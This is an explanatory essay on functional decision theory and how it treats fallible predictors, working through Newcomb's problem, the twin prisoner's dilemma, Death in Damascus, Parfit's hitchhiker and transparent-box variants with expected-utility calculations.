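# Functional decision theory and imperfect predictors

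## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere that function is run or modelled. Her decision function is the abstract rule that takes her from beliefs, goals and observations to an action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, designed the theory largely for cases in which a predictor has already modelled the agent and acted on the forecast. Predictors who sometimes err pose a problem for FDT, because it can require an agent to take an option that is certainly worse for her even when she can see that the predictor has made a mistake.

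FDT is a latecomer to an older quarrel between two other theories, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

### Expected utility, causes and evidence

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much an agent wants it. Acts rarely guarantee a particular outcome, so decision theorists assign each act an expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability if the agent performs the act. Both sides of the debate agree that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

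In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to spend a week studying for an exam. Her utilities are 5 for passing without studying, 1 for passing after studying, −2 for failing without studying and −8 for failing after studying. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study, though the margin is small.

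A dominance argument favors an act because it is better whether or not some condition X holds. This reasoning is safe only when X is independent of the act. For the student, having fun is better than studying both if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). But the argument fails because studying raises the probability of passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out about a similar student. The two standard decision theories differ over what "independent" means.

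An act can cause an outcome or be evidence for it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a medical example in which this difference matters for a choice. A gene makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also gives them a taste for chewing gum, while the gum itself protects the throat a little. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk for both groups, but it is also evidence of a higher risk, because most chewers carry the gene.

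Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given what one knows. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A CDT agent chews the gum. An EDT agent, on a straightforward reading of the theory, leaves it alone, and most people find that hard to defend. (Some evidentialists argue that their theory permits the gum after all, but Yudkowsky notes that the same defence is thought to lead to the causal answer in Newcomb's problem as well.)

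The EDT and CDT formulas differ only in how they weight the possible states of the factors that the act has no causal influence over. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write K for these factors and A for the act. An EDT agent weights each possible K by Pr(K | A), its probability given that she performs A, while a CDT agent weights it by Pr(K), its unconditional probability.

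### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, thought up the puzzle to which the two theories give different answers. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor called Demon has already forecast her choice and gone away. He put the million in box B if he forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if he forecast two-boxing. His forecasts have been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

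| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick reported that "to almost everyone, it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that people split almost evenly between taking one box and taking both. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

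Let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent asks how likely box B is to be full given each choice, and her sums are these:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in discussing EDT, but give the correct $990,000 in discussing FDT.) The calculation assumes that Demon is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, which a 99% record overall doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that the agent has not already made up her mind. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero for her, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined and she can't compare the two options.

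A CDT agent takes both boxes. Her argument goes like this:

1. Demon has made his forecast and left. Box B already contains the million or already contains nothing, and nothing the agent does now will change which.
2. Suppose it contains the million. Two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets her $1,000,000.
3. Suppose it contains nothing. Two-boxing gets her $1,000 and one-boxing gets her $0.
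4. There are no other possibilities, and two-boxing is $1,000 better in both. So she should take both boxes.

The student who wanted to skip studying could make versions of steps 2 to 4, but she was not entitled to step 1, because studying did affect whether she would pass. A causal decision theorist can therefore reject her argument and accept this one. An evidentialist replies that causal independence is the wrong test, because the contents of box B are still probabilistically linked to the choice, just as passing was linked to studying. Schwarz observes that each side accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

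The CDT agent does not need to know how likely box B is to be full. If that probability is q, one-boxing has a causal expected utility of q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is.

Schwarz develops the argument by imagining that a friend of the agent helped Demon pack the boxes. The friend knows what is in box B and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, so the agent already knows what she would recommend. I don't think this refutes one-boxing, but it does show that a one-boxer has to accept going against what a fully informed well-wisher would advise.

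The CDT agent can reason this way and still be realistic about her prospects. Demon can follow her reasoning, so she should expect box B to be empty and to go home with $1,000. She would love the box to be full, but she doesn't think her choice can cause that.

### Why Demon need not be perfect

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the puzzle doesn't depend on a perfect predictor, although people often tell the story with one who has never been wrong. For David Lewis, a leading defender of two-boxing, the essentials are that the million is causally independent of the choice and that it depends on some process with predictive power. The process can run before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it, and it doesn't have to predict well. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, EDT and CDT disagree once Demon's accuracy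 exceeds 50.05%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. In Schwarz's version, both get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner, who thinks much as she does, will choose whatever she chooses. Silence then gives her an expected sentence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and confession gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. An EDT agent therefore stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, since confession shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. The partner is in effect the predictor in Newcomb's problem, with 80% accuracy and no special powers, which is a fair answer to the objection that the problem is too far-fetched to matter.

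Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes when the Demon's predictions are 100% accurate. Some philosophers disagree, holding that the choice is then between a million and a thousand, so one-boxing is plainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal decision theorist's reply that the one-boxer is certain to get her million but would have done better by taking both boxes.

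Perfect prediction does change which outcomes occur. With an infallible Demon, nobody leaves with $1,001,000 and nobody leaves with nothing. At 99% accuracy, about 1% of one-boxers open an empty box and about 1% of two-boxers collect $1,001,000. In the original problem these mistakes hardly matter to the choice, because box B is opaque and the agent can't tell beforehand whether Demon has made one. If she could, she would know what each option pays and would no longer be choosing between gambles.

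### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers can reply to the dominance argument that they end up richer. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a million to turn down, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so it isn't paradoxical that a rational agent does badly in it. Schwarz compares one-boxers with people who fly business class. They are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class didn't make them rich, and it would be poor advice for someone who wants to be. A two-boxer can likewise say that one-boxers get more money because their box was already full when they chose.

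Lewis did not expect this to change anyone's mind, and called the dispute a standoff. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the reply because they think Demon responds only to the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Whether such earnings can show which choice is rational is a separate dispute.

Causal decision theorists concede that an agent who hears about the game before Demon makes his forecast has every causal reason to turn herself into a one-boxer, because that will cause Demon to fill the box. Yudkowsky (2010) points out that a CDT agent would irrevocably resolve to one-box at that stage if she could. She would not resolve in advance to give up gum, because that would not change her genes. A causal decision theorist can therefore consistently approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box and still condemn the act of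 one-boxing when the time comes. This position is uncomfortable, and FDT's predecessors mostly began by rejecting it.

### Where FDT came from

According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the central argument of the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to deal morally with people who share it, because having it benefits the agent most, and that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) similarly makes the rationality of an action depend on how the agent deliberates, and holds that the right way to deliberate is the one that makes the agent's life go best. Yudkowsky and Soares list that article among their forerunners, along with 2006 work by Gary Drescher, whom they credit with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

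Functional decision theory descends more directly from work on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky had discussed a "timeless" decision theory there without publishing it. Wei Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon and wrote up an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's post considers an AI that can read its own source code and asks what follows if its algorithm returns one output rather than another for a particular input. Any program that calls this algorithm, or a logically equivalent one, with that input will receive the same output, and a predictor's simulation of the agent could be one of those programs. Dai's algorithm also has no explicit step for revising its probabilities when the input arrives, which is why it was later called updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as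 the one with the best policy, a full plan from observations to actions, as judged by the beliefs it held beforehand.

Yudkowsky published his own account of timeless decision theory in 2010. The theory treats an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that other processes may also be carrying out. An agent who follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and chews the gum, whereas neither EDT nor CDT, as usually read, recommends both choices.

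FDT is the successor to that theory, and its structure is close to CDT's. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, FDT keeps the causal form of the expected utility formula but changes which things count as outside the agent's influence. A CDT agent counts Demon's forecast as outside her influence because her act comes too late to affect it. An FDT agent does not, because the forecast depends on the same decision function as her act, so she one-boxes.

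## Subjunctive dependence and the FDT decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between Demon's forecast and the agent's decision function subjunctive dependence, and they explain it with pocket calculators.

### Two calculators

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither machine affects the other. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum.

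Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. In Newcomb's problem, the shared function is the agent's decision function. She computes it by deliberating. Demon forecasts her choice by working out what his model of her would choose. The model could be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. An FDT agent therefore thinks of Demon's model as a sort of twin of her.

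The inference works even if the calculators are imperfect. A cosmic ray might disturb the circuits of one, or the observer might misread the display. These possibilities make the match less certain, but they don't remove the reason to expect it. Likewise, Demon's forecast and the agent's act are logically guaranteed to agree only insofar as he has made no mistakes. The definition thus allows for a fallible predictor, though it doesn't specify how inaccurate his model can be before he is no longer computing her function.

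The matching displays don't require an ordinary common cause, such as the shared inventions from which all calculators on Earth descend. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, and the displays still match. On their account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

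Suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Had the scribe picked out a green one, that would have made no difference to the color of the Tokyo machine. The colors are only correlated, and an FDT agent ignores mere correlations when she weighs her options.

The color test is easy to apply because the scribe could have bought a green calculator. Applying the same test to the displays means asking what they would show if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, which is impossible. A supposition that could not be true is called a counterpossible. FDT needs one whenever an agent considers an option she will not choose, because a decision function, like a sum, has only one result for a given input. Critics regard this reliance on counterpossibles as one of the theory's weakest points.

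### Cooperating with a twin

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how subjunctive dependence can change a choice. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way and weigh the same considerations. The agent's winnings are as follows, and the twin's mirror them:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
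|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A CDT agent defects for the same reason she takes both boxes. Her twin also defects, so each receives $1,000.

An FDT agent reasons from the fact that her twin is going through the same reasoning. If it leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, and if it leads to defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. Their shared reasoning cannot lead them to choose differently, so she ignores the two cells of the table in which they do and cooperates.

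An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates too. She would give the same weight to any correlation between the two choices, whether or not a shared function produced it. An FDT agent cooperates only if the other player's choice depends on her decision function, and otherwise defects as a CDT agent would.

This puts FDT at odds with standard game theory, in which rational players who meet only once defect. Soares discusses the conflict in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Game theorists assume that the players have common knowledge of one another's rationality, which Soares argues more or less amounts to common knowledge that everyone follows CDT. If everyone followed FDT instead, and everyone knew it, the players would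 cooperate. He seems right, but the players would have to know a good deal about how their opponents think, and few people know that much about a stranger.

### Intervening on the act and on the function

The verbal argument leaves it unclear what exactly an agent supposes when she considers each option. To make this precise, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a formula for expected utility that all sides can accept:

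EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Here a is an action, x is everything the agent has observed and U(o) is the utility of o. The hooked arrow marks a hypothetical, so P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the scenario the agent imagines when she considers doing a. EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in how she should construct that scenario.

An EDT agent evaluates an action a by conditioning on it, asking what she would believe if she learned that she had done a. Suppose she can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she learned that she had picked up the $1, she would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had actually picked up the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been $99 poorer. Causal and functional decision theorists agree that a choice should depend on what would happen, not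 on what one would infer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised an operator called "do" for calculating what would happen if a variable took a certain value. It works on a graph in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a variable to one it directly influences. The operator sets the variable to the chosen value, deletes the arrows that lead into it and recomputes everything downstream. All other variables keep the probabilities they had.

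In the chewing-gum case from Yudkowsky's earlier paper, the causal graph has arrows from the gene to chewing, from the gene to abscesses, and from chewing to abscesses. Setting "chewing" to "yes" deletes the arrow from the gene to chewing, so the agent's probability of carrying the gene doesn't change. If that probability is 50%, her risk of dying is 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% if she chews and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% if she doesn't, so she should chew.

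Both CDT and FDT use this operator:

- **CDT:** choose the action a that maximizes E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- **FDT:** choose the action a that maximizes E[V | do(F = a)]

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value according to the agent's probabilities P and her graph G. In the CDT rule, Act is the node for what her body does and Obs is the node for what she has observed. In the FDT rule, F is short for a node that Yudkowsky and Soares write as FDT(P, G, x), with the inputs underlined. It stands for the output of FDT when FDT runs on her probabilities, her graph and her observations. A CDT agent therefore intervenes on a physical event, and an FDT agent intervenes on a mathematical fact. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put this in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." (The rules also treat observations differently,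 which matters once the agent can see into the boxes.)

The change makes no difference for many everyday choices. If the act causes every correlation between itself and the rest of the world, all three theories give the same advice, as when they tell the student with the exam to study. Their advice differs when something correlates with the act without being an effect of it, as Demon's forecast does.

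Supposing that FDT outputs an act is easily confused with supposing that the agent performs it. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the paper's wording conflates the two. Many causal decision theorists would agree that an agent should ask what would happen if she took one box, and would dispute only the answer. An agent following FDT instead supposes that FDT has a certain output for this problem, which would change the behavior of every FDT agent who has ever faced it. Schwarz would drop all talk of what would happen if the agent performed the act, and the FDT rule above does not need it.

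*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which FDT differs from CDT. In the paper's version of FDT, the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and her graph records logical as well as physical influence. Only the first difference is needed for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The agent's rule is already in place when Demon makes his forecast, and the rule physically influences him, so even a purely causal theory recommends one-boxing when applied to rules.

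MacDermott and colleagues imagine the twins as two agents with identical source code, which a compiler turns into a working program for each. If intervening on the agent's rule means changing only her own compiled program, the twin's program stays the same and she should defect. If it means changing what the source code compiles to everywhere, the twin's program changes too and she should cooperate. FDT's recommendation to cooperate depends on this second, logical interpretation.

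### A model that contains itself

An FDT agent's model of the world has to include a node for the output of FDT when run on that same model. This apparent circularity is hard to avoid because Demon, the predictor, has modelled how the agent will decide given all her beliefs, including her beliefs about Demon. To work out what he would have forecast if her deliberation had ended differently, she needs a variable in her model for the outcome of that deliberation.

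Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference harmless for two reasons. First, the agent can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, just as she can write "the answer to question 5" before she has worked it out. Second, Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that a model can contain a complete description of itself without going on forever. An example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. It stores a template of its text and a rule for inserting a quotation of the template into the template, and following the rule reproduces the whole program.

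This answers the charge of circularity, but the theorem doesn't specify, and was never meant to specify, what else would change if the node had a different value.

### Newcomb's problem, node by node

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem with F at the top. Arrows run from F to Act and from F to Prediction. A separate node called Accurate also has an arrow to Prediction. Prediction determines whether box B is full, and the contents of box B together with Act determine the payoff. The agent works through the graph twice, once for each output:

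| Node | Depends on | If F is "one box" | If F is "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | F | Takes box B | Takes both |
| Accurate | No other node | Yes 99%, no 1% | Yes 99%, no 1% |
| Prediction | F and Accurate | "One box" 99%, "both" 1% | "Both" 99%, "one box" 1% |
| Box B | Prediction | Full 99%, empty 1% | Full 1%, empty 99% |
| Payoff | Act and box B | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 |

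The last two rows give an expected utility of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures the EDT agent reached. So the FDT agent takes only box B.

A CDT agent's graph is almost the same, with a node for her predisposition in place of F. She intervenes at Act, which cuts it off from the predisposition and leaves Prediction and box B unchanged. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, who favors CDT, describes the output of the agent's algorithm as in effect a "common cause" of her decision and Demon's forecast. Both graphs contain a common cause, but only the FDT agent reasons as though she were setting it.

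Unlike an EDT agent, an FDT agent can compare her options even if she is already certain of her choice, because she can set a node to a value that had probability zero.

In this graph, no arrow leads into Accurate, so Demon has the same 1% chance of error whether the agent's function outputs one-boxing or two-boxing. The EDT calculation needed the same assumption, which can fail. A predictor who almost always forecasts two-boxing would have an excellent record in a population of two-boxers but would almost always be wrong about one-boxers. Representing this predictor would require an arrow from F to Accurate.

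The single node also covers every kind of mistake. Demon may have misread his notes, modelled the agent's reasoning badly, or suffered a random physical fault. The graph represents all of these together as a 1% chance that the forecast is the opposite of what she does.

### If she is sure the box is full

An FDT agent can follow this argument in advance, so she is almost certain she will take one box, and therefore about 99% certain that box B is full. It may seem that she should now change her mind and take both boxes.

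Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her confidence doesn't affect the comparison. When she considers taking both boxes, she supposes that her decision function outputs two-boxing. Demon's forecast depends on the same function, so in that scenario he has probably left the box empty. She can be sure that the box is full and still hold that it would probably have been empty if she had been going to take both. She thinks it foolish to imagine her act changing while the output that produces it stays the same, and this doesn't require her to believe that any signal travels back in time.

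This shows that FDT gives stable advice, since the agent's growing confidence that she will one-box never becomes a reason to two-box. This result will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who can point to the agent's own beliefs about the box in front of her. If she holds fixed a 99% chance that the box is full, taking both boxes has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one. The FDT agent can accept this arithmetic but rejects holding the contents fixed, and the argument for rejecting that must come from something other than the graph.

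### Two kinds of dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the CDT agent's dominance argument for two-boxing begs the question. Anyone who calls one act better "whatever else is the case" has to decide what to hold fixed while the act varies, and the causal argument holds the forecast fixed. They compare this to watching a working calculator add 6288 and 1048 and imagining that it displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336.

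Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different dominance principle. One output of a function dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, when everything that depends on the function changes too. By this standard, FDT agents never choose a dominated option. They argue that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own kind of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

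Levinstein and Soares describe a case in which the two kinds of dominance conflict. Death has perfectly predicted where an agent will be tomorrow and has already chosen to come for her there. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to speak with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, or $500 after the cost of the climb.

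| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus is the worst option in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules it out. The CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent holds fixed that Death will be wherever she goes, so she compares only the payoffs on the table's diagonal, which are $0 for either city and $500 for Olympus. She chooses Olympus, as does an EDT agent. It is hard to see the CDT agent's choice as sensible, since she is certain she will not escape.

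Death never errs, and that is why FDT's dominance principle settles his case without any probabilities. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible Demon, the principle doesn't settle anything. The natural way to apply it is to hold fixed whether Demon is accurate, since that is the one thing in the graph that doesn't depend on the agent's function:

| | Demon is right | Demon is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
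| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing is far better if Demon is right, and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if he is wrong, so neither dominates the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that switching to two-boxing leaves the agent worse off if one holds fixed that Demon is almost always right, but this compares averages, which a dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary. With an imperfect predictor, the FDT case for one-boxing depends entirely on expected utility, and so on Demon's 99% accuracy.

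### Where the graph comes from

Her choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on the arrow from F to Prediction. Without it, box B would be equally likely to be full whatever her function output, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. FDT takes the graph, including this arrow, as an input, so an agent must know what depends on her decision function before she can apply the rule.

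Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally have an operator that takes any mathematical statement, true or false, and gives what the world would be like if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they require a graph that already contains the answers and apply Pearl's operator to that. Pearl also worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same assessment.

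A predictor's track record doesn't determine whether his prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye color and bases his forecasts on the fact that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows his method will take both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her function output. Yet elsewhere in the paper they say that a reliable predictor's forecast will depend on the agent's algorithm whatever method he uses, even if he only consults an appointment book. The eye-color predictor is reliable about most blue-eyed people, so reliability can't be enough to establish dependence. They acknowledge that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm. It also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together, since a fallible predictor may be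 running only an approximation of the agent.

Levinstein and Soares give a general version of the rule for an agent who doesn't know which graph is right. She calculates the expected utility of each output under each graph and weights the results by how probable she thinks each graph is. Suppose she gives probability w to the graph in which Demon's forecast depends on her function, and the rest to one in which he bases it on eye color. One-boxing is $979,000 better under the first graph and $1,000 worse under the second. She should therefore one-box if w × $979,000 is greater than (1 − w) × $1,000, which is true when w exceeds about 0.1%. A slight suspicion that the forecast depends on her function is therefore enough, though she still needs some basis for choosing w.

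MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and compare it with what the rival theories require. An EDT agent can get her probabilities by watching similar people make the same choice and recording how they fare. A CDT agent could in principle use a randomized trial that assigns people to one box or two, as long as Demon can't foresee the assignments. An FDT agent would have to find out how the world would look if a piece of source code compiled differently everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues know of no observation or experiment that would show this, even in principle.

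Kocurek doubts that a single graph or ordering will work for every problem and suggests tailoring graphs and orderings to particular applications. Artificial agents might learn which ones yield the most utility in typical cases, although he admits that a proper account of how to assess these dependencies would be more satisfying.

Vivek Hebbar attempts such an account in *Operationalizing FDT*, published on LessWrong in March 2026. Hebbar thinks some logical facts "cause" others in a sense that shows up in patterns of probability, much as physical causation does. For instance, if A influences C only through B, an agent who knows B should learn nothing more about C from A. The agent can draw a graph of these influences, check whether her probabilities for the logical facts fit it, and revise the graph until they do.

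The check works only while the agent is unsure of the facts. Once she knows that her algorithm one-boxes, that fact has probability 1 and no longer correlates with anything. Hebbar suggests that the agent return to an earlier state of belief in which she knew less, or count two facts as linked when their shortest proofs share steps. Hebbar doesn't work out either idea in detail, and the agent must still start by writing down "an intuitive guess" at the graph.

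## Choosing after seeing what the predictor did

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor forecast. FDT's advice is harder to accept when she can see the result of the forecast before choosing. Even if she sees a million dollars that nobody can now take away, FDT still recommends that she take only the million and leave the other $1,000.

### A ride out of the desert

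In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver there, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. The man is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying the reward will be worse for him. So he knows he would break the promise, the stranger can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit argues that the man can't decide to keep his word, even though that decision would get him home, because he knows he won't keep it.

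Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they get there. He can't enforce the deal, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

A CDT agent doesn't pay, because she is already safe and paying gains her nothing. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because once she knows she is in the city, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver will almost certainly give her a ride.

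In the wiki article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver asks the agent questions such as "Have you really thought through what you'll do?" and watches her face as she answers. The problem arises even if he is only fairly good at reading faces, as long as the agent would pay more than $1,000 for a better chance of survival.

Whether FDT recommends paying an ordinary human driver is less clear. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post defending FDT, concedes that a random driver can't inspect anyone's decision theory but points out that people constantly reveal information about the rules they follow. A commenter replies that the driver sees only facial expressions that correlate with the decision and doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If the commenter is right, the driver resembles the predictor who looks only at eye color, and an FDT agent would keep her money. Yudkowsky and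 Soares's verdict assumes that the driver's judgment depends on the agent's decision function.

### Two transparent boxes

Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if he forecast that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, he left box B empty. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

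A CDT agent takes both boxes, as she did when box B was opaque. An EDT agent now takes both too. In the original problem, one-boxing was evidence that box B contained the million, but an agent who can already see the million learns nothing more about the box from her choice. She is choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000. An FDT agent takes only box B, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both.

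MacDermott and colleagues have Demon forecast what the agent would do on seeing that box B is full. His 99% accuracy is the probability that this forecast matches what she would do in that case, even if she never sees a full box. Without that condition, Demon would fill box B whenever he forecast one-boxing, and the agent could make any forecast wrong by resolving to take one box only if box B was empty.

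Yudkowsky and Soares call one-boxing here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. Demon and the driver each provide a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they forecast that the agent will afterwards give up $1,000. The payoffs bear this out:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable forecast, agent gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favorable forecast, agent keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
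| Unfavorable forecast | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last row assumes that the agent takes the $1,000 from box A if box B is empty. Each figure in the right-hand column is then $1,001,000 higher than the figure beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads people, and they put little faith in intuitions that vary with it. One story makes death in the desert vivid, and the other a pile of cash. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. That betrayal may be more than framing, though. If an agent minds breaking her word, the utilities in the table are wrong for her, and a CDT agent who minded enough would pay the driver too. The common willingness to pay is therefore weak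 evidence for one-boxing.

### How an FDT agent uses what she sees

A CDT agent who sees a full box conditions on that observation, so she drops every possibility in which the box is empty. An FDT agent keeps those possibilities and uses what she sees to determine which output of her decision function to intervene on.

Her graph for this problem contains two such outputs of her function: F(full), for when she sees a full box, and F(empty), for when she sees an empty one. Demon's forecast depends on F(full) and on whether he is accurate. The forecast determines what is in box B, and therefore which of the two outputs her body carries out. Since she sees a full box, she sets F(full) to each option in turn and keeps F(empty) fixed. Let q be her probability of taking both boxes if box B is empty.

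- **If F(full) is "one box":** Demon is right 99% of the time, and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she finds box B empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. Her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000.
- **If F(full) is "both boxes":** Demon is right 99% of the time, so she finds box B empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. Otherwise she finds it full and gets $1,001,000. Her expected utility is 0.99 × q × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000.

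Demon's forecast doesn't depend on F(empty), so the agent loses nothing by taking both boxes when box B is empty, and q should be 1. A policy of one-boxing when box B is full then has an expected value of $990,010, while a policy of two-boxing when it is full has an expected value of $11,000.

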